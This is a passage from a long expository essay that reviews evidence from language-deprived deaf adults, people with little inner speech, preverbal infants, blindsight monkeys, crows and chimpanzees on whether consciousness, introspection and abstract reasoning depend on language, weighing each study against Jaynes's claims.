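In *A Man Without Words* (1991), the sign-language interpreter Susan Schaller describes a deaf 27-year-old Mexican man, whom she calls Ildefonso, that she met in Los Angeles in the late 1970s. Nobody had taught him a language, and at first he only copied her signs. Schaller turned to an empty chair and pretended to teach an imaginary student the sign for "cat" while Ildefonso watched. After days of this, he suddenly understood that the sign stood for something. He began pointing at things to learn their names, and then he wept.

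By then he had entered the United States, found work and learned to avoid the border police. He must have had access consciousness, and he surely felt pain. It is much harder to know whether he had ever reflected on his life. After he learned to sign, he was reluctant to talk about the time before, which he called dark. His tears suggest that he understood what he had been missing, but Schaller is the main witness, and she may have read too much into them.

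Helen Keller described her mind before she had words. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months, and Anne Sullivan began teaching her when she was six. In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller wrote that before her teacher came, "I did not know that I am," and that she had neither will nor intellect. If her account is right, it supports Jaynes and may go further than he does.

Keller's other memories don't fit this description very well. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalls noticing that other people talked with their mouths instead of making signs as she did. She touched their lips, moved her own, and flew into a rage when nothing happened. She once locked her mother in the pantry and laughed as she felt her pounding on the door. Soon after Sullivan arrived, Keller locked her in a room and hid the key. Hiding the key strongly suggests that she had a will, and she probably had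 some idea of what Sullivan would want.

Keller wrote about this from memory some twenty years later, in words she had not had at the time. She might not remember introspecting because she had never done it, but she could easily have done it and forgotten, since most adults remember very little of what they thought at five. She had also not been entirely without language, since she had begun to talk before her illness and was using dozens of signs of her own by the time Sullivan came.

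### Mistaken beliefs in Nicaragua

Researchers can avoid relying on such memories by testing deaf adults who still have little language. Deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language until a school in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s, and the pupils created one. The first group of signers had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, while those who joined later had more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two groups in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009).

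The researchers tested whether the signers understood that a person can believe something false. Scientific American describes one picture story in which two boys put a toy under a bed, then one leaves and the other moves the toy. According to The Transmitter, the signers completed each story by choosing one of two pictures. The correct picture for this story shows the first boy looking where he left the toy. Adults who had grown up with the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed the test. Over two years, some signers' language developed, and so did their understanding of false beliefs.

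Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language promotes this understanding beyond what social experience contributes. They followed the same people for two years, which makes their case stronger than a single comparison would. But people learn signs for thinking and knowing in conversations about what others think and know, so it is hard to separate the effects of the signs from those of the conversations.

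Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adults who had not learned even this new language. These *homesigners* live among hearing people who don't sign, and communicate with gestures they have invented. To avoid complicated instructions, Gagne and Coppola let the participants fall for a trick themselves. Each participant picked the best of three plates of biscuits, then discovered that the biscuits on the fullest plate were ceramic. In a second task, a matchbox turned out to contain a key. The participants then earned money by predicting what a newcomer would choose.

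| Group | Language | Average schooling | Passed with biscuits | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | Gestures of their own | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First group of Nicaraguan signers | The new sign language, from age 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | Spanish from birth | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, for example by choosing the plate with two real biscuits. But they did as well as the other groups at judging what someone else could see, how an object looked from another side and what an out-of-date photograph would show. Five of the signers had taken a similar test ten years earlier and had not improved.

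Four homesigners are too few to show much. None of them passed the biscuit test, and four of the eight Spanish speakers did. If having a language made no difference, all four passes would still come from Spanish speakers about 14% of the time. The failure of the other four Spanish speakers is also a reason to doubt the test. The Spanish speakers had talked all their lives and worked on farms or in family businesses, and it is hard to believe that half of them did not know that people make mistakes.

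Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, argues that researchers trust such tests too much. Deaf people who learned language late often fail them, but in everyday life they do much that requires understanding other people's minds. Gagne and Coppola mention another difficulty with the tests. Deaf people learn from experience that hearing people know things they don't, so they may expect a hearing person to know about the ceramic biscuits.

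*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* provides better evidence that the failures are not just misunderstandings of the task. It describes studies of deaf children whose language was delayed. The children with larger vocabularies, and those who better understood sentences like "He thinks that the toy is under the bed", reasoned better about false beliefs, even in tasks that used as few words as possible. Language therefore seems to help people develop this ability, though it may not be the only way.

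The homesigners also raise a problem for Davidson's view that surprise requires the concept of a belief. A man who picks up a biscuit and finds that it is ceramic is presumably surprised, so on this view he has that concept, although he failed the test and never learned a conventional language. Davidson could answer that the man's gestures are a language, and they do have some grammar, including something like a subject. But then homesigners are not evidence of what people are like without language.

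Predicting someone else's mistake is different from introspecting. A homesigner who expects the newcomer to know about the biscuits might still look back on a quarrel with regret, and these tests would not detect it. Failing them also doesn't show a general inability to think. Fedorenko and colleagues note that deaf people who grow up with little or no language can learn mathematics and follow chains of causes, though they develop some kinds of reasoning late.

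### People with little inner speech

Some people who have a language seldom talk to themselves in it. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random, asks them to note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and later interviews them about it. People sampled at random moments are talking to themselves 20% of the time on average, according to *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, but individuals vary widely. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten samples from each of 30 students for a 2008 study. Some students reported no inner speech in any of their samples, and the highest rate was 75%.

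Ten samples can miss something a person does only occasionally. Someone who uses inner speech 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of not using it at any of the ten beeps. In a group of 30 such people, about three would seem to have no inner speech.

Hurlburt's interviews are more informative about what people experience when they aren't using words. Some people report what he calls *unsymbolized thinking*, a definite thought without words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would collect her in his car or his truck, and she noticed neither words nor pictures. If her report is accurate, a person can be aware of a specific thought without putting it into words at that moment. But she could have forgotten the words by the time she made her notes, as Watt suspected Marbe's observers had.

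Questionnaires are easier to give to many people than beepers, so researchers can use them to find people with very little or very frequent inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) selected participants from 1,037 people who had answered questions about their inner speech, and tested 46 who reported relatively little and 47 who reported a lot. They proposed the name *anendophasia* for having no inner speech.

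In one test, participants saw five words and typed them in order. Those with less inner speech put an average of 3.4 words in the right place, compared with 3.8 for the others. In another, participants decided whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. When the names rhymed and had similar spellings, such as "bone" and "cone", those with less inner speech were right 84% of the time and the others 92%. The two groups did about equally well at switching between adding and subtracting, and at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs.

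The differences in memory and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task, which suggests that speech helps with these tasks whether it is silent or aloud. But only 13 of the people with less inner speech had talked aloud in the memory test, and because they chose to do so, they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

These results don't show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The questionnaire measures how much people tend to use inner speech, not whether they can use it. People counted as having little inner speech if they averaged 3.5 or less on a five-point scale, so someone slightly above the midpoint could qualify. The deficits are also modest and occur in tasks that involve the sounds or order of words.

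One result comes closer to introspection. People with less inner speech said they went back over past conversations and practised future ones much less often, and both differences were larger than one standard deviation. The woman who lay awake after an argument was doing something similar to going back over a conversation. But conversations consist largely of words, so it isn't surprising that people who seldom hear words in their heads rarely replay them. They might instead picture the other person's face and feel ashamed. Jaynes could accept that too, since he doesn't think narratizing has to be verbal.

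## Experiments with infants and young children

Infants are a better test of the developmental claim than homesigners because they are more numerous and researchers can test the same abilities before and after they learn to talk. Babies understand a few common words by about nine months, and many say their first word at around a year, but a one-year-old has no words like "or", "same" or "remember". If one-year-olds can already reason by elimination, or tell when they are unsure, they don't need those words to do it.

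### Faces at the edge of visibility

When a face flashes on a screen between distracting patterns, adults sometimes notice it and sometimes don't. Early activity in the brain's visual areas grows steadily with the length of the flash. A later response, about 300 milliseconds after the face appears, is almost absent when adults report seeing nothing and jumps when the flash is long enough for them to see the face. The French neuroscientist Sid Kouider and his colleagues (2013) took this jump as a marker of awareness and looked for it in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months, who wore caps fitted with electrodes. According to *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains* (Bower, 2013), the faces at first flashed too quickly for even an adult to notice, then stayed on the screen longer.

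The late response appeared in all three age groups. It began after about 750 milliseconds in the older infants, but was weaker and began after about 900 milliseconds in the five-month-olds. Kouider and his colleagues concluded that five-month-olds can consciously see a face, but take much longer to do so than adults.

Infants cannot say whether they consciously saw something, so the researchers assumed that the response means the same thing in a baby as in an adult, although it came about three times as late in babies. Even in adults, the response is not a perfect sign of experience. Passos-Ferreira, in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, notes that similar responses can occur in comatose patients. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Michael Pitts and their colleagues found that the response largely disappeared when adults saw a picture but did not have to report it. If the response reflects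 preparing a report more than seeing, a baby could see a picture without producing it.

Babies' vision also differs from adults', so displays designed for adults can be misleading when used with babies. Four dots around an object can stop adults from seeing it if the dots stay on the screen after the object vanishes, but infants under seven months still respond to the object. *Infants' visual perception without feature-binding* reports that infants under six months also don't experience an illusion that makes older infants and adults pair colours with the wrong direction of motion. The probable reason in both cases is that young infants' brains send little feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones. Some theorists think visual experience depends on this feedback, so on their view the babies may not consciously see at all. Passos-Ferreira suggests that the dots may disrupt only a later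 kind of feedback that experience does not need, though she admits that this is speculative.

### Several imperfect markers

Because any single marker may mislead, Tim Bayne, Lorina Naci and their colleagues looked for a group of markers that appear at about the same age. Their review, *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), concludes that recent research favours an early beginning, at or near birth. In a later paper, Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, say more cautiously that consciousness is likely by five months, if not earlier. They rely mainly on four kinds of evidence:

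| Marker | What happens | Youngest infants showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at a broken pattern | The brain responds when a familiar sequence of sounds changes | Newborns |
| Alternating networks | One brain network becomes less active as another becomes more active | Newborns |
| Attentional blink | A baby misses a picture while still processing the one before | 4–5 months |
| McGurk effect | Seeing lips say "ga" makes a spoken "ba" sound like "da" | 4–5 months |

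In the sound test, researchers repeatedly play four identical tones followed by a different one, until the listener expects the different tone. Then they play five identical tones, which can surprise only a listener who remembers the earlier sequences. Awake adults show a late response to this change, but sleeping and comatose adults don't. Newborns show a similar response, which Passos-Ferreira considers strong initial evidence that they are conscious, although they might be detecting the change unconsciously.

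The attentional blink is more disputed. Lee, Tsurumi and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional blink in infants under 7 months*, found no blink in infants of five and six months. But those under 180 days old could not identify even a single face when each picture lasted 100 milliseconds, so the test may have been too fast for them. Leroy, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants*, used a slower test with four-month-olds. They showed a teddy bear, then a face to one side. The babies missed the face if it came 400 milliseconds after the bear. At 800 milliseconds they noticed it only on the left, and at 1,200 on either side. They were less likely to notice the face on trials where they were more absorbed in the bear. This would be expected if the two pictures were competing for something like the global workspace that Carruthers now identifies with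 consciousness.

Other signs of consciousness appear later. In *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), Taylor and Bremner accept the method but object that Bayne and his colleagues chose early markers. Taylor and Bremner's markers include pointing, intentional control and explicit memory, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The two groups of markers conflict less than they seem to, because a conscious baby could easily be too clumsy to point. The later markers may also belong to a different kind of consciousness, closer to access consciousness or introspection.

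The case for early experience is therefore fairly good, though it doesn't show which experiences babies have. Frohlich and Bayne say they can't easily apply their method to pain, because researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a young infant is feeling pain or its nervous system is only registering damage. A committed higher-order theorist could still deny that young infants have any experiences, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, but none of these experiments supports higher-order theory.

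### Umbrella or doll?

"Or" is an abstract concept, since nothing looks or feels like an "or". *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (Cesana-Arlotti, Martín et al., 2018) tested whether infants of 12 and 19 months could use the concept to work out what was in a cup. The infants watched films in which, for example, an umbrella and a doll with identical tops went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. The screen then dropped to reveal the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup.

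Sometimes the cup turned out to contain an umbrella instead. The 19-month-olds looked at this impossible result for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds for the doll. The 12-month-olds looked at the umbrella for 7.6 seconds and the doll for 6.2. The infants might just have been reacting to seeing the same object twice, so in further films the impossible ending showed two different objects and the possible one showed the same object twice. Infants of both ages still looked longer at the impossible ending.

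Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also measured how the infants reacted when they could first have worked out which object was in the cup. Their pupils widened more than in films where they had seen which object the cup picked up, and they shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup in 71% of trials rather than 50%. Adults who watched similar films reacted in much the same way but faster.

An infant could also reach the right answer without thinking "umbrella or doll". Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, propose that she keeps a record of two objects and their locations. When the cup appears, she no longer knows where either object is. When she sees the umbrella, she records its location, which leaves one object and one location to match. She never has to consider that the umbrella might be in the cup, or rule it out. Updating the record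 would take effort, so it would also explain the wider pupils and the glances at the cup. Jasbi and colleagues add that the shift in gaze was not statistically significant in the 12-month-olds alone.

Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, describe a similar explanation as possible but unproven, and tried tasks to which it does not apply. In one, they hid a single object in one of two containers, so there was no second object to match with a second place, and then showed the infant that one container was empty. At 15 months infants failed to choose the other container, at 17 months they had some success, and by 20 months they did well. Even then, they might have been avoiding the empty container without becoming any surer that the object was in the other one, which would require something like "not" but no "or".

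Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025) have since reported in *Core Logic* that 14-month-olds can use elimination to work out what someone prefers, and are surprised when the person then acts against that preference. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier results to a special skill for tracking objects. It doesn't completely rule out matching, which could work whenever two things have to be paired with two unknowns.

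Whichever explanation is right for one-year-olds, children seem able to rule something out before they understand the word "not". Feiman, Mody and Carey reported in 2017 that children begin to understand sentences like "It's not in the bucket" only after they turn two, several months after they can use the sight of an empty container to rule it out. Bermúdez already allows that creatures without language can rule things out in this simple way. Children later go further. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, asked two-year-olds to point at "the dax" when they could see a ball and an unfamiliar object. Even children who were already looking at the unfamiliar object tended to glance back at the ball before they pointed, as if to rule it out. But these children could talk, so the study can't show what reasoning is like without language.

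### Words that help children see relations

The American psychologist Dedre Gentner has shown that words can help children notice abstract similarities. In one of her tasks, a preschooler watches someone hide an object in a box with three shelves, then looks for another object in the same place in an identical box. Gentner and Christie (2006) describe earlier work in which children did better if the experimenter used words like "top", "middle" and "bottom". The task is harder if the two boxes have distinctive things on their shelves in different orders, because a child who saw the first object hidden behind a toy car tends to look behind the car in the second box. *Relational Language Helps Children Reason Analogically* (Gentner, Simms and Flusberg, 2009) reports that relational words also helped children match two pictures by the relation between the things in them, when a tempting look-alike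 pointed to the wrong answer.

Mary Jo Rattermann and Gentner (1998) found that familiar words greatly improved three-year-olds' performance on a matching task. The experimenter and the child each had a set of three objects that increased in size. The experimenter hid a sticker under one of her objects, and the child had to find another sticker under the object of the same relative size in the child's own set. Three-year-olds often chose the object of the same actual size instead. When the experimenter called the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, three-year-olds did about as well as five-year-olds who had not heard the names.

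The experimenters decided which children heard the words, so these results are much better evidence that words improve reasoning than a finding that talkative children reason well. They show that words help, but not that children need them. In 2015, Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Gentner showed babies of seven and nine months several pairs of toys in which the two toys either always matched or always differed. When the babies then saw pairs of new toys, they looked longer at those with the unfamiliar relation. Apparently they had noticed sameness before they could talk. Some apes and birds can notice it too. Gentner's evidence suggests that babies can detect a simple relation without words, and that words later help them find such relations when something more obvious distracts them.

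### Knowing that one is unsure

As noted in the first section, an infant who keeps track of her own uncertainty could be a counterexample to the developmental claim about introspection. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, a 2016 paper by Louise Goupil and Kouider, describes infants who come close to this. In one experiment, 55 one-year-olds saw a face flash for 50 to 300 milliseconds on the left or right of a screen. After a delay, it reappeared clearly in the same place. After looking towards one side, infants could keep waiting, switch sides or give up. They waited longer if they had chosen correctly, and their brain responses to mistakes resembled adults' responses to their own errors.

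In another 2016 study, Goupil, Margaux Romand-Monnier and Kouider let 20-month-olds point to the box where they remembered seeing someone hide a toy. Some had learned that they could ask a parent for help instead. These children asked more often when they were less likely to know the answer, and they made fewer mistakes than children who didn't have that option.

These children were monitoring their own knowledge before most of them could say "I don't know". This is metacognition as defined here, so at least a simple kind of metacognition does not depend on words for mental states. It is less clear that the one-year-olds were introspecting. A faint memory of the face might just make an infant lose interest sooner, without any thought that the memory is faint. Asking for help is harder to explain this way, because the child has to do something about not knowing. But she may have learned only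 that turning to a parent works when no box seems attractive. By 20 months, she also understands a lot of speech.

### Mirrors and early memories

At about 18 months, most toddlers touch their own face when they see a dab of paint on it in a mirror. Younger children treat the reflection as a playmate, or touch the mirror. Norbert Zmyj, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?*, infers that the toddlers who touch their own face have an idea of themselves and compare it with the reflection.

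Many toddlers also start to say "me" and "mine" at around this age. Michael Lewis and Douglas Ramsay (2004) found that children who recognised themselves used more personal pronouns and engaged in more advanced pretend play. Learning pronouns might help a child form an idea of herself, or she might need that idea before she can use them. Brain development could also produce both.

The mirror test is an unreliable guide to a sense of self. When Tanya Broesch and her colleagues gave a version of it to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years, only two passed. The oldest had been talking about themselves for years, so most of these children probably knew the face was theirs but did not know how to react to the mark. Passing the test also does not demonstrate introspection, because a child can know what she looks like without thinking about her own thoughts.

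Memory is closer to what Jaynes meant by consciousness, because he counted reminiscing as part of it. Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne (2002) showed children aged 27 to 39 months a machine that seemed to shrink toys. A child put a toy in the top, turned a handle and took out a smaller copy. The researchers asked parents which relevant words the child could already say. Six months or a year later, the children had learned many more of these words. They could recognise the toys in photographs and show how to work the machine, so they remembered it. But when they described it, no child used a word she couldn't say when she first saw the machine.

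This is striking evidence that the words children have during an event limit how they later talk about it. It leaves open whether they could relive the event silently, because nobody can tell from a child's description what she pictures. The limit also has exceptions. Gwynn Morris and Lynne Baker-Ward found in 2007 that some two-year-olds could use a newly learned word to describe an older memory, at least with some prompting. Keller's stories about her life before she had words for it would be another exception, if she remembered the events herself rather than hearing about them from her family.

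Adults forget nearly everything from these years, which Macphail took as a sign that there had been no self to have the experiences. Tristan Yates, Nicholas Turk-Browne and their colleagues (2025) found evidence against one version of this argument, that infants do not form memories of their experiences at all. They scanned 26 awake infants aged 4 to 25 months as they looked at photographs of faces, objects and places. Shortly afterwards, they showed the infants some of the photographs again next to new ones, and took longer looking at an old photograph as a sign that the infant remembered it. The hippocampus, on which adults' explicit memory depends (Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe 2025), had been more active when infants first saw the photographs they later seemed to remember.

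The effect was clearest in infants over a year old, many of whom would have known some words. But learning words would hardly explain why the hippocampus responds to an unfamiliar face, and a baby's brain changes in many other ways during that year. The infants had to remember the photographs for only a minute or two, and recognising a photograph is much simpler than remembering an afternoon. Still, adults may have formed memories as infants and later lost them, or lost the means of retrieving them.

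### Zelazo's levels of consciousness

The Canadian psychologist Philip David Zelazo has proposed an account of childhood that is the nearest thing in developmental psychology to Jaynes's claim that each child learns to be conscious. He thinks consciousness grows as the brain becomes able to feed an experience back into itself and process it again. With each round, the child can stand further back from what she is experiencing:

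| Level | Approximate age | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Birth | Feel and react to what is present, without reflecting on it |
| Recursive consciousness | End of the first year | Identify an experience as being of something, such as a dog |
| Self-consciousness | End of the second year | Recognise that an experience or action is her own |
| Reflective consciousness | 3 years | Keep two rules in mind and choose between them |
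| Further reflective consciousness | 4–5 years | Use a higher rule to switch between two sets of rules |

Zelazo's best-known evidence for the last step comes from a card game. A child sorts pictures of red and blue rabbits and boats by colour, and then the experimenter asks her to sort them by shape. Three-year-olds usually go on sorting by colour, even though they can say where the rabbits go in the shape game. Most five-year-olds switch easily. Zelazo argues that the younger child knows both sets of rules but can't reflect on them and see that she has to choose between them. She may also see this but be unable to stop doing what she has just practised.

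Language matters in this account because naming something gives a child a way to keep it in mind and think about it. Sophie Jacques and Zelazo tested this by asking four-year-olds to pick two pictures that matched in one way, such as colour, and then two that matched in another, such as shape. Many children managed the first choice but not the second. They did better on the second if either they or the experimenter had said why the first pair went together.

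That result and Gentner's fit Zelazo's account well, because in each case hearing or saying a word changed what children could do next. But neither experiment required children to think about their own minds. The mirror and toy machine studies come closer to testing children's sense of self and memory, but they may show only that language and self-reflection develop at the same time. In a 2007 experiment, Reese and Newcombe taught randomly chosen mothers to ask their toddlers more open questions about things they had done together. By the age of three and a half, these mothers' children told richer stories about their past. They had learned something like Jaynes's narratization through conversation, although they may have become better at describing their memories without remembering any better.

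Unlike Jaynes, Zelazo thinks that newborns already have experiences, and that the higher levels depend on the slow growth of the prefrontal cortex as well as on language. He doesn't think a child needs metaphors about an inner space to reach them. If he is right, any child with a normal brain who grew up among people who talked to her would have reached the highest level by about five, even in Hammurabi's Babylon.

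## Experiments with animals

Infants hear people talking from birth, so language may already have influenced what a one-year-old can do. Most macaques and crows never learn anything like a language. If an animal without language can see consciously, judge its own memory or recognise sameness, that ability doesn't depend on language. But animals can't describe what they see, and like people, they may respond to many things they don't experience.

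### Monkeys with damaged visual cortex

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for blindsight in three macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, a light flashed in one corner of a touchscreen and the monkey had to touch the spot where it appeared. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even on the side affected by the damage. The second task added trials with no light, on which the monkey had to touch a white square. When a light flashed on the affected side, the monkeys touched the square, as if nothing had appeared.

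In the first task, the monkey has to choose a place, much as blindsight patients have to guess where an unseen light is. In the second, it can answer that there was no light. A monkey that can locate a light but classifies it as absent seems to be processing the light without being aware of it. If the damage took that awareness away, healthy monkeys presumably have it.

The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that the second task has a more complicated rule. Remembering it might have taken up so much of the monkeys' attention that they missed lights they would have consciously seen in the first task. Allen-Hermanson doubts that damage to the visual cortex would affect memory and attention in this way, but agrees that a fair test has to use the same lights for both questions.

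In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) did this with two macaques, which answered by moving their eyes. Suppose a monkey detects a light on a fraction *d* of trials and guesses between two places on the rest. It will choose the correct place on a fraction *c* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 of trials, so *d* = 2*c* − 1. A monkey that chooses correctly 93.8% of the time should therefore detect the light 87.6% of the time.

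| Light | Monkey | Right place when forced to choose | Expected detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Normal side, very faint | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Normal side, very faint | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

On the affected side, both monkeys failed to report many lights that they could apparently locate. This mismatch did not occur with faint lights on the normal side, so dim vision alone doesn't explain it. Yoshida and Isa admit, however, that a monkey is deciding how to get juice when it answers, whereas a human patient is reporting what she sees.

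Another experiment suggests that such monkeys are less sure of what they see on the affected side. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021), a signal appeared when monkeys found a hidden target. They could learn from the signal even when it appeared on the affected side, but they then kept searching, whereas they stopped when it appeared on the normal side.

A monkey named Helen lost the primary visual cortex on both sides and at first seemed completely blind. Humphrey sat and played with her, and recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. She did this unprompted, whereas blindsight is usually described as a matter of forced guesses. If Helen had no visual experience, an animal's skilful and unprompted use of its eyes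 is weaker evidence of experience than it seems, but nobody knows that she had none.

### Cues that help when seen and mislead when unseen

Healthy animals can also provide evidence. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 36 people guessed which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward. A star appeared beside one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star stayed long enough for people to see it, they quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds and a pattern then masked it, they said they had seen nothing, but they chose correctly less than half the time, apparently because the unseen star drew them to the wrong side.

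Rhesus macaques did the same. They learned to use the long cue, but with the brief one they were right only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials.

The brief star had the opposite effect to the long one. If it were just a weaker version of the long star, it should have helped a little or made no difference. Ben-Haim and colleagues take this reversal as a sign of two kinds of processing, one conscious and one not. But a machine could show both effects without being conscious if it were built to turn towards any flash and to learn, by a slower process, to turn away from long ones.

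The American psychologist Robert Hampton makes a related objection in the commentary *Animal consciousness* (2021). People can unconsciously learn complicated skills and the rules of artificial grammars, so it is odd that they should need consciousness just to look away from a star. Hampton thinks researchers need a theory of what consciousness does before they can infer it from such a task. Without one, the experiment shows only that monkeys respond as people do, both when people say they see the star and when they say they don't. That is some evidence that monkeys see it too, mainly because their visual systems are so similar to ours.

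### Neurons that follow a crow's answer

Birds are a harder case because their brains have no layered cortex. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) trained two carrion crows to report whether a mark had appeared on a screen. Some marks were so faint that a crow reported them only some of the time. After a short delay, a cue showed the crow which response meant "yes", so it could not prepare a particular movement before the cue.

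The researchers recorded single neurons during the delay. Early activity mostly depended on how bright the mark was, while later activity predicted whether the crow would report it. This later activity differed with the crow's answer even when the faint mark was the same, so it did not depend on the stimulus alone. It also could not have been preparation for the movement, since the crow didn't yet know which one to make. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, concludes that birds' brains can carry out the computations for consciousness much as primates' brains do.

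But the later activity could also reflect an unconscious decision, or the effort of remembering it until the cue. Hahn, Fongaro and Rose (2025), in *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows*, recorded from an area they compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex and found that its activity reflected attention to things the birds were holding in memory. Holding information in memory and using it to answer is close to access consciousness, so the crows are good evidence of access consciousness but weaker evidence of phenomenal consciousness. Their brain activity, like the infants' late responses to faces, may have more to do with reporting a stimulus than with seeing it.

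Theories of consciousness don't settle the matter either. Gianmarco Maldarelli and Güntürkün reviewed the evidence in *Conscious birds* (2025) and argued that many species probably have sensory consciousness. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), an overview of the journal issue that included their review, reports that the data on birds are so far consistent with all three theories they considered, including global workspace theory. It describes the evidence that birds are self-aware as less clear.

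### Declining a memory test

Monitoring one's own memory is closer to introspection than seeing a light is. In a 2001 study, Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from several others. Before some tests, the monkey could decline. It got a favourite food if it took the test and was right, and a less attractive food for certain if it declined. On other trials it had to take the test.

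The monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, so they tended to decline when they had forgotten the picture. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both.

An animal might decline a hard question without detecting anything about its memory. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), gives the example of a dolphin that had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for lower tones. It could press a third paddle to skip the question, and did so mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. The dolphin may have felt unsure, but it may also have learned that tones in this range rarely led to a reward. It could also have used its own hesitation as a cue, or pressed the third paddle only because it was not strongly drawn to either of the other two.

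Hampton's results with monkeys are harder to explain in these ways. The monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they could not have learned which ones to avoid. They had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not yet have hesitated over the answer, and declining did not compete with choosing a picture. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always when Hampton had not shown them a picture. Hampton tentatively concludes, by elimination, that they were probably responding to the state of their own memory.

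Rhesus monkeys can do something similar with memories of sequences. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) reports that they made more mistakes about which of two pictures had come first when the pictures had been close together in a list, and that they were also more likely to decline to answer in those cases.

By 2019, Hampton was writing that some metacognition in monkeys appears to be based on introspection. He uses "introspection" for any response that depends on private access to one's own mental state, and allows that this might happen without consciousness. A car's fuel light responds to the level in the tank, though nothing in the car thinks about fuel. In the same way, a monkey might detect that a memory is present without recalling its content or thinking of the memory as its own. The experiments are therefore good evidence that simple metacognition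 does not require language, but not that monkeys introspect in the sense that matters to Jaynes.

### Two shoes and two apples

Animals can also show whether an abstract concept requires language. Suppose a chimpanzee sees a pair of identical shoes and then has to choose between two other pairs:

| Pair | Objects | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | Two identical shoes | Same |
| First choice | Two identical apples | Same |
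| Second choice | An eraser and a padlock | Different |

The correct answer is the apples. They don't look like shoes, so the chimpanzee can't get it right by comparing the objects. It has to notice that the shoes match and that the apples match, and choose the apples because the relation is the same. On another trial, it might see the eraser and padlock first and have to choose a cup and a paperweight.

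For a long time, only apes trained to use symbols as a kind of language had reliably passed this test. In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) tested three chimpanzees with much simpler training. These chimpanzees had learned to choose a heart-shaped token when they saw two matching things and a diagonal bar when they saw two different ones. A fourth chimpanzee, Sarah, had learned to use strings of symbols.

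*Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001) reports that Sarah was right on 81% of trials and the other three trained chimpanzees on 91%, 81% and 84%. The tokens were absent, and the chimpanzees got a reward whatever they chose, so they were not learning the answers during the test. A fifth chimpanzee, with neither kind of training, scored 53%, about the same as guessing.

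The tokens may have made a hard problem easy. A chimpanzee that has learned to connect matching pairs with a heart can think of the heart when it sees the shoes and again when it sees the apples, so it only has to match one heart with another. This agrees with Gentner's finding that words help children notice relations, and it suggests that the benefit does not require a full language.

However, one untrained chimpanzee is a poor comparison group. He also scored only 70% when he had to match objects that looked alike, so he may just have been bad at such tests. Oden, Thompson and David Premack provided better evidence in 1990, when they tested infant chimpanzees without symbol training. After handling a matching pair, the infants spent less time on a second matching pair, even though the objects were new. They apparently noticed the relation, but they could not learn to use it to make choices.

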